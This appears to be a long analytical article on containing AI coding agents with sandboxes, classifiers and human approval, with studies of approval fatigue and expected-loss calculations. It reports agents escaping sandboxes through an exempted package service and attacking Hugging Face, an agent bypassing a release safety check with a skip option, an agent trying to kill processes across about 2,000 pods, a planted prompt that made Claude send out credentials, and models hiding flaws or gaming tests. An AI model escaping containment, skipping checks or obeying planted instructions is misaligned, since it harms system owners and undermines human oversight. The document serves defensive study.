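Part of OpenAI's boundary also worked. On 9 July, an agent that had already taken over its virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly, and the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service, which OpenAI had exempted from the rule against outside connections and which had flaws of its own.

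A simple calculation shows how ability and the number of exceptions interact. Suppose an agent can reach *n* services that have internet access, and has probability *p* of finding a usable flaw in each. If the flaws are independent, the probability of at least one way out is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The values of *p* below are invented.

| Chance of finding a flaw in each service | 3 services | 30 services |
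| :- | :- | :- |
| 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 10% | 27% | 96% |

An agent that is five times as likely to break any one service is less likely to escape the small boundary than the weaker agent is to escape the large one. More able models raise *p*, but developers can reduce *n*, and doing so becomes more valuable as models improve. A 27% risk would still be unacceptable for most purposes. If the agent also had to defeat a second, independent barrier with a 10% chance of success, the risk would fall to about 2.7%. But barriers are seldom fully independent. At OpenAI, the package service offered a way around several barriers at once. Agents that share discoveries also effectively make many more attempts.

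Before the July incidents, Anthropic had drawn a different lesson from its own products. It wrote that the standard components, such as gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor, had been dependable, and that the proxy it built itself had failed. This supports using software that has survived years of attacks. But in the Cowork case, the proxy enforced the allowlist it was given, so a standard proxy with the same allowlist would have let the same files through.

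The later incidents weaken the lesson further. Artifactory is a commercial product that OpenAI had installed rather than written. On 19 July, agents also took over one of OpenAI's machines through a flaw in Linux, which is standard software. The flaw had recently become public, so prompt updates might have prevented its use. Anthropic's own evaluation incidents did not depend on a flaw in any component.

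It seems more useful to ask whether a component's designers expected hostile code to run inside it. gVisor was built to contain such code. Artifactory, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, but OpenAI relied on it to do so. Even a component built for containment needs the right settings and regular updates.

Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute have built a benchmark that measures how well models can break out of containers, which can help developers track this ability as models improve. Developers can also use capable models to test their own defences, as Anthropic has done with its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the company's sandbox tooling to reach outside systems. It did find that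 models had used misconfigurations, though none led to harm outside the sandbox.

An agent's ability also doesn't determine how often it will try to get out of its sandbox. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

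Most of these agents also ran under unusual conditions. In their tests, OpenAI and Anthropic asked models to attack computer systems and left out safeguards that customers normally have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a single agent might have been enough to find a way out and post it for the others.

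## How well do people approve an agent's actions?

The failures of 2026 might seem a good reason to have a person approve each action instead. Whether that would be safer depends on how well people do the job. Suppose an agent makes *N* requests, a share *d* of them are dangerous, and the person who reviews them has a miss rate of *m*. Then about

*N* × *d* × *m*

dangerous actions will run. A boundary that takes this person's place has to let through no more harm than that, which is a lower standard than perfection. The value of *m* should come from people as they actually work, busy and partway through a project. An ideal reviewer who reads every request would set the standard too high.

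### Approval rates and ways around the prompts

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. It also said that approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people face many requests, had appeared within weeks. In August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. Anthropic does not explain the difference. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have made more harmless requests.

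Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests for single actions. Users evidently read some of what they approve. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, and those reasons seldom apply to a command that runs a test.

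A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. If *f* is the reviewer's false-alarm rate, the share of requests approved is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d* × *m*.

A reviewer's overall approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests they stop. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer who stops all of them and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones will approve 97% overall, as will a reviewer who stops none of them and refuses 3% of the harmless ones. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, Codex's Auto-review approved almost every ordinary escalation request but still stopped most of the dangerous ones.

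Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue, because they record decisions to stop reviewing. According to Anthropic, about half of command-line users had rules that allow shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, so a boundary in those sessions would not replace any human review.

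*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions ran without a prompt. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` does not show what the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to damage.

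### One dangerous command in a coding session

To measure a miss rate, researchers have to show people dangerous requests and count how many they approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor, who worked in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never caused anything dangerous to run.

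The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two stopped, and subtraction gives the remaining numbers.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

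People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%). If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone, which, as Willison observes, let 11% through.

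Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If the timing was not random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

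Developers might do better on their own projects. The testers were working on unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read closely and less chance of noticing that a command named the wrong folder. But the command should have been easier to catch than a harmful request in real work, which can look routine, because it was clearly dangerous and the testers knew that someone was evaluating them. The study's results don't show which of these influences was stronger.

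Anthropic also designed the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Anthropic doesn't list the commands or say how many different ones the vendor used. The choice of commands matters because the classifier's accuracy varies with the test, and it did much worse when researchers made the user's requests deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so the published results cover only one kind of reviewer error, approving harmful requests.

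The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for ordinary flaws in the study to explain fully. Developers who caught three times as many of the commands as the testers did would still have caught only about 41%.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

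Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the testers, these users were doing their own work and could suffer real losses.

However, both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged a different share of sessions in each mode. Suppose, hypothetically, that people ran equal numbers of sessions in each mode, and that 63 in each contained severe unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not publish the real counts. The flagged share could plausibly be higher in auto mode, because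 it lets an agent work for longer, with more chances to do something that looks suspicious.

Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, which would make approval look worse than it is. The grading is also uncertain, because a model judged both the harm and what the user had asked for. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but alone it would be weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

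### Habituation

People paid less attention to repeated warnings long before agents existed. Security researchers call this habituation, and *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings for chatbot users, describes it as paying progressively less attention and complying less often. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2010 which found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when these resemble familiar boilerplate, and research from 2012 which found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they install an app. It also cites a 2013 study in which the effectiveness of warnings depended strongly on their design.

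Software developers describe similar habits with agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. About 48% of the survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant approval defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

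Their attention also varied with the request. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous, but it offers less protection against a routine command with a harmful effect.

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may still approve some of the agents' actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the figure was 61%. Reviewing code afterwards cannot replace checking actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

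Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample was representative. Respondents may also be reluctant to admit carelessness, in which case the true rates would be higher.

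Some of the decline in step-by-step approval may come from users letting the agent proceed and stepping in when it goes off course. According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly drifting from its task if the user is watching and understands what it is doing, but it comes too late for a single command that permanently deletes something.

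*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent's work has gone wrong. Thirty-six participants worked on Python tasks with a coding agent, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking people how sure they were would not have identified most of the missed defects.

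Some of the tasks had a defect that made the checks fail visibly. When the next task had a hidden defect, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second group contained only six people, and across all tasks, participants caught hidden defects about equally often before and after a visible failure. Still, the result suggests that a visible failure may sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants were also reviewing finished code, which gives a reviewer more time and more to examine than most permission prompts do.

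### Do people do better when danger is more common?

In two independent experiments on approval, people caught more than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond those goals. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive actions (96 of 238) and refused about 6% of the required ones.

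Thirty of the 96 approvals were for one excessive action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without it, the approval rate falls to 32%. But 12 of the 34 participants in this group let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

Yan had another group set rules first. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, participants could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask, or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the assistant asked them about under these rules. This rate may be higher than the first group's partly because the "never" rules had already blocked some actions that cautious participants would have refused. But even counting those automatic refusals, 60% of the excessive actions ran, compared with 40% in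 the first group. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rule-setting group.

In the other experiment, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 86% in Anthropic's study.

Dangerous requests were far more common in both experiments than in Anthropic's. People who find something to refuse every minute or two have a reason to keep reading the requests, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones. Real work is probably closer to Anthropic's test, so the 40% and 55% figures may overstate how well people review an agent's actions in practice. The three studies also had different participants and tasks, so the rarity of dangerous requests may explain only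 part of the gap between their results.

People can also fail to notice an attack when no prompt draws attention to it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, with agents that an attacker had compromised. When people got only a warning at the start, 8.6% reported anything unusual or said they were unsure. People with technical expertise did no better than the rest.

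In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator using websites and could reject its actions. According to Hossain and colleagues, this oversight helped people avoid manipulative designs but also narrowed their attention and required more mental effort.

### More informative prompts

People miss some harmful actions mainly because the prompt leaves out what they need to know, rather than through inattention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that a bare request for permission leaves users "essentially guessing".

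Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

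They tested four prompts, each with 20 participants, who made 120 decisions about unsafe requests and 120 about harmless ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
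| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect, for instance that the attachment contains individual invoice rows, may have helped further. The adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranged from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless ones.

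A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of how people check an agent's record of its steps. A new interface that made the details easier to navigate made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy better as the prompts improved, so the effect probably depends on how easily people can check what the display shows.

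Reminding or interrupting people helps somewhat. When Li and colleagues added a constant reminder beside each of the agent's replies, the share of people who noticed something wrong rose from 8.6% to 20%. A dialog that stopped the task until they responded raised it to 25%. The session lasted about 40 minutes, too short to show whether people would get used to the dialog over weeks of work.

Closer review also takes time. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' study, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the most effective prompt. Participants made only 12 decisions each, while a developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Few people could review every request that closely, so somebody has to decide which ones need it.

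## When can a boundary replace a person who approves each action?

A person who approves each action can in principle stop any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody foresaw. A boundary stops only what its designers ruled out, but it treats the last action of a long session exactly as it treats the first. It can take the person's place if four conditions hold:

- The owner can restore everything the agent can reach inside the boundary, or can afford to lose it.
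- Nothing harmful can leave the boundary.
- The agent cannot change the boundary.
- Someone or something checks the agent's output before it takes effect elsewhere.

Together these conditions cover damage inside the boundary, immediate damage outside it through an open connection, and later damage outside it when people use what the agent produced. If the agent could change the boundary, none of the other conditions would hold for long. The conditions don't have to hold perfectly, because human approval isn't perfect either. In Anthropic's test, people approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands.

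### Cases that fail one condition

Suppose an agent sorts scanned letters for an archive. It has no network access and cannot change its own settings, and an archivist checks the sorted folder before publishing it. But the folder holds the only scans, and the archive has returned the letters to their owner. If the agent overwrites half the scans with blank pages, the archivist will notice but won't be able to repair the damage. A rule against deleting files would not prevent this, because overwriting a file also destroys its contents. The archive should give the agent a copy of the scans and keep the originals where the agent cannot change them.

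Giving an agent a copy of confidential data does not keep the data confidential. Suppose an agent analyses a copy of a shop's customer database in a disposable container, and an analyst checks its report. The container's fixed network rules allow access to one code-hosting site so that the agent can download software. If the agent uploads the customer list there, deleting the container will not undo the leak. An agent in a disposable environment can also harm third parties, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

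An attacker can also make an agent spend money. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes attacks that make an agent use up computing power or calls to outside services, and recommends limits on the resources an agent can consume. A boundary around an agent that can call paid services therefore needs a spending limit as well as a network rule.

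In the next case, a developer gives an agent a copy of a project, closes the network and reviews every proposed change to the code. The network rule is in a settings file inside the agent's workspace, and the harness reads that file at the start of each session. If the agent adds a host to the file, the change has no effect until the next morning, when the harness starts a new session that allows connections to that host.

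A boundary can also weaken over time, even if no one changes it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can then exploit an approval that should have lapsed. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets, such as passwords, do not build up inside it.

Suppose an agent writes login code in a sealed container that it cannot alter and that holds only copies of the company's files. The company's release system publishes any code that passes the tests. The agent's code passes but accepts expired passwords. The damage happens on the company's servers, where the sandbox has no effect. NVIDIA's advice on sandboxing explicitly excludes harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility.

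Checking output therefore lets people review later and less often. In the example from Trębacz and colleagues, a person would have to answer 720 requests over 10,000 actions. With a suitable boundary, the same person might instead read a few finished changes. Those reviews still need care, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the hidden defects. Tests that the agent did not write can catch some of the defects reviewers miss, as can releasing a change to a few users first.

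The four conditions can apply to individual actions, even if few useful agents meet all of them as a whole. An assistant that works in its user's browser, for example, can send messages and make account changes that nobody can undo. NVIDIA suggests sorting actions into four tiers. In the first, a company lists critical files that the agent may never touch, even with the user's approval. In the second, the agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. In the third, it may carry out a few named operations elsewhere. In the fourth, which is the only one that needs a person to decide each case, the harness refuses any other action unless the user approves it.

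When several agents work together, the owner also has to consider what each can get the others to do. An agent that cannot send email is not contained if it can leave instructions for one that can.

### Calculating the expected loss

A boundary and a reviewer reduce harm in different ways, which a simple formula makes visible:

expected loss = harmful attempts × miss rate × loss per harmful action.

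A reviewer lowers the miss rate. A sandbox or a bounded tool caps the loss.

Take the 720 boundary-crossing actions from Trębacz and colleagues, and assume that 1 in 1,000 is harmful, which gives an average of 0.72 harmful attempts. Assume also that each harmful action costs £10,000 if it runs. With people who miss 86.4% of dangerous actions, the expected loss is

0.72 × 0.864 × £10,000 ≈ £6,221.

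With a classifier that misses 17%, it is

0.72 × 0.17 × £10,000 = £1,224.

The company could instead let all 720 actions run without review but change what they can reach. It might give the agent a test database and a token for a single code repository. If this caps each loss at £500, the expected loss is

0.72 × 1 × £500 = £360,

even though nobody stops anything. A sandbox that simply refused all 720 actions would reduce the loss to zero, but it would also prevent the work that needed them.

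In general, a cap alone does better than a reviewer alone if the cap is smaller than the miss rate times the uncapped loss. Here, the cap has to be below £1,700 to do better than the classifier, but only below £8,640, about 14% less than the uncapped loss, to do better than the people.

These results combine figures from different settings. The 720 actions come from Codex, while both miss rates come from Claude Code. The miss rate for people comes from planted commands, while the classifier's comes from real overeager actions. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, and using that rate would lower its expected loss to £792.

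The assumed share of harmful actions is a guess. Auto-review denied seven of the 720 requests, but this doesn't show that any were harmful, because at its measured false-alarm rate of 0.9% it would deny six or seven even if all of them were harmless. Doubling the assumed share would double every figure but not change the ranking.

The formula also leaves out reviewing time and false alarms. Hossain and colleagues measured 16 seconds per decision for short prompts. At that rate, a person would need more than three hours to answer 720 requests. A classifier with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would wrongly block about three of them.

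If 1 in 100 harmful actions is catastrophic and costs £10 million, perhaps because it destroys the company's only customer records, the average uncapped loss per harmful action rises from £10,000 to £109,900.

| Control | Harmful actions that run | Expected loss without a catastrophe | Expected loss with a possible catastrophe |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 0.72 | £7,200 | £79,128 |
| Person | 0.62 | £6,221 | £68,367 |
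| Classifier | 0.12 | £1,224 | £13,452 |
| £500 cap, no reviewer | 0.72 | £360 | £360 |

The classifier is still much better than the person, but its expected loss is now more than twice the person's earlier loss. An average also understates the problem for a company that could not survive losing £10 million. Over 1,000 batches like this one, or 720,000 requests, about seven attempts would be catastrophic. A classifier with a 17% miss rate would have about a 71% chance of letting at least one through. Reducing that chance to below 1% would require a miss rate under about 0.14%, far lower than any reviewer has achieved in the tests of overeager actions.

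The cap produces the best result in the table only because the calculation assumes that it always holds. If it failed for 1 in 100 harmful actions, the expected loss would rise from £360 to about £1,148, mostly because of those failures. That is only slightly lower than the classifier's expected loss when no catastrophe was possible. The failures also aren't random, since an agent may search for them, as OpenAI's agents did.

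Using both controls helps if they fail in different cases. A classifier that caught 83% of harmful actions inside this imperfect boundary would reduce the £1,148 to about £195. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". But the safest way to handle a catastrophic action is to make it impossible. If the agent has no credential that can delete the customer records, and the records have a backup it cannot reach, the reviewer's miss rate matters much less.

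### Five jobs

The conditions lead to different arrangements for different work.

| Job | What decides during the work | Who decides before the result takes effect |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Editing code in a disposable container | The boundary | A developer, who reviews the finished change |
| Office work by someone who cannot read commands | A boundary set by an administrator | The user, who checks documents and messages |
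| Overnight research runs | The boundary, and a model reviewer for exceptions | A researcher, in the morning |
| Production changes | The boundary, while the agent prepares the change | An engineer responsible for the live system |
| Payments | Code, up to a fixed limit | Someone with authority over the money, above the limit |

Editing code in a disposable container comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Anthropic publishes a reference container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. The project inside should be a copy, and the developer's login keys should stay outside. The agent can then edit, break and rebuild the code repeatedly. If someone mounts a home directory containing those keys, deleting the container no longer undoes the harm. The developer decides whether to accept the change when it leaves the container, and should check the tests and build scripts as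 well as the main program, because tests and scripts also run on other machines.

In office work, the user may be unable to judge what the agent proposes. Anthropic recommends that administrators set an absolute, always-on boundary for such users. The user can still decide things they understand, such as which folder to share, whether a spreadsheet's totals look right, and whether an email is going to the right person. An approval prompt should therefore show the finished email rather than the command that sends it.

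The shared folder is the weak point because it often contains the only copy of someone's work. In Cowork, a hijacked agent can still damage that folder, so the company needs backups stored elsewhere. Connecting the agent to email or other services also lets it act outside the virtual machine.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. A classifier will therefore make many decisions for people who do not write software. The announcement's safety figures are specific to Claude Code. An office assistant's typical mistakes, such as sharing a draft with the wrong client, may be easier or harder for a classifier to recognise than a destructive command.

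No one is awake to approve each action during an overnight research run. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro uses auto mode to run research agents that try to improve evaluation scores overnight and return finished code changes by morning. If an agent reaches a limit at 2 a.m., it can find another method, ask a model reviewer or stop, but it would have to wait for a person to respond.

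The main danger is that research agents often share computers with other people's work. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the small groups of containers that a cluster runs together. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the processors that train AI models. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An account that let the agent stop only jobs it had started could have provided the same protection without relying on the classifier. The agent also needs a limit on computing time, because a faulty loop could spend a month's budget overnight.

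In the morning, the researcher has to check whether a higher score reflects a real improvement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. A research agent could similarly raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The researcher can guard against this by keeping a second test set outside the boundary and testing the finished work on it.

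Production changes fail two conditions because the live system is not disposable and changes to it take effect immediately. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent tried to restructure a production database. In another case, a release command failed a safety check, and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check.

An agent can work freely on a copy of the production system, where it prepares a change, tests it and writes instructions for reversing it. An engineer then approves that exact change, and a separate tool applies it. The agent never holds the production password. If the agent revises the change after approval, the approval no longer counts. Some changes need no individual approval. For example, a tool might send 1% of visitors to a new version and switch them back automatically if errors rise. This works for a page layout but not for a change that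 deletes records.

People did badly in the tests, but there is some reason to expect better results from an engineer who reviews two production changes a day. The engineer has more time for each change than a tester who sees dozens of prompts, and knows the system better. People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment also caught more harmful requests when the prompt explained what the action would do. However, neither that experiment nor Anthropic's tested engineers reviewing changes to their own live systems, so the engineer's approval should add to a limit on the damage, not replace it.

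Payments are hard to reverse, but a tool can easily cap their size. The invented refund tool allows at most £50 per refund and £500 a day, so a person need not approve each refund if the shop can afford to lose £500 a day until someone checks the accounts. A person should decide on any payment that exceeds a cap or goes to a new recipient. They should check the recipient's account number against a source that the agent did not supply, since a forged invoice may have misled the agent.

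In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. A payment limit enforced outside the agent would reduce the loss even if nobody read the logs.

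The same guidance recommends approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well for high stakes. If two model reviewers each missed 17% of harmful payments and their errors were independent, about 3% would get past both. But if both read the same forged invoice, they could make the same mistake, and the second would catch almost nothing that the first missed.

### Harm that a boundary cannot recognise

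A boundary can restrict where an agent writes, but it cannot ensure that the work is good. An agent might leave out a row of costs, misquote a contract or write a test that always passes, all through ordinary edits to files it has permission to change. Auto mode does not help much because its classifier does not check such edits, so somebody has to read the changes afterwards.

Bad work can also outlast the session that produced it. A note that an agent saves for itself is an output, and it takes effect when a later session loads it. A planted instruction in such a note can outlast the container where the agent first read it, and may reach a later agent with access that the first one lacked.

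Anthropic says that a growing share of what agents read persists between sessions, and it expects wider use of classifiers that scan this content at startup. Discarding all memory would be more reliable than scanning it, but less useful. A compromise would be to keep memory in a file that a person can read, record where each entry came from, and save earlier versions so that someone can restore a clean one. An agent with more access should not load notes from an agent that read untrusted text unless somebody has checked them.

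Even inside a sound boundary, a model that hides its intent could put a subtle flaw in the code that the user wanted and wait for a person to approve and publish it. The expected-loss calculation would then underestimate the loss, because it uses a miss rate measured mostly on overeager actions and planted commands, while a deceptive model would choose actions that it expected the reviewer to miss.

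For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues call for additional monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning. Anthropic argues that monitoring reasoning and blocking actions complement each other. Blocking can stop a forbidden action when the model conceals its reasons, and monitoring can reveal a plan when the actions look harmless. If both the reasoning and the actions look harmless, neither method will help, and safety depends on limiting what the agent can reach and testing what it produces.

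An agent can also do harm when its own user unknowingly passes on a harmful instruction. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt hid instructions to steal the employee's cloud credentials among routine steps, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs.

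The 24 runs measure how reliably one prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them too. Asking for approval would probably not have helped much, because the request would have gone to the same employee who had trusted the email. A network or file rule would not have depended on that employee's judgement.

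Staff discussing the exercise nearly created a second problem by posting the working prompt in an internal Slack channel, because some of the company's agents read Slack. After someone pointed this out, Anthropic added a distinctive string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Investigators can spread a planted instruction by discussing it where agents can read it.

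A boundary offers no such protection if the harmful instruction falls within the agent's permissions. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write almost anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the group that may delete logs. This is a confused deputy problem, and the remedy is to limit each request to the authority of the person who made it. The guidance also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and running agents where they cannot write to logs at all.

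### Official guidance and the law

The companies that sell agents advise people to stay involved in high-stakes work. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier post on auto mode, it called a 17% miss rate a large improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Trębacz and colleagues say agents should eventually have the same permissions as employees, but that this is not yet possible. In a footnote, they say the "far future" they have in mind could begin in late 2026.

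Government advice is more cautious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They ask organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Anthropic, by contrast, says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused a year earlier. It argues that the benefits justify this if engineers can limit the damage.

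The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand. Their examples of actions where errors have serious consequences are system resets, outbound network connections and deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Codex meets this requirement fairly well, because the sandbox determines which actions need review. Auto mode meets it less well, because people write the rules but a model decides how they apply to many actions.

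The guidance sets no standard for how well the approver must perform. If a company asked a person to approve every outgoing connection from a coding agent, it could recreate the volume of prompts that led users to stop reading them. The company could avoid this by classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which the guidance also calls for. A fixed rule could then allow downloads from the company's own package store, while uploads of customer data would wait for a person's approval.

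The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

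Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Its strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even this rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A company could therefore let a high-risk agent take many steps without approval. But a sandbox alone would probably not satisfy the law, because someone must still be able to understand what the agent is doing and intervene. Stopping the agent safely may also take planning, since interrupting it halfway through a database change can leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

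The Act also addresses automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers must enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of this tendency. They also find that the Act divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between the companies that provide systems and those that use them. Awareness may not be enough, since in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review.

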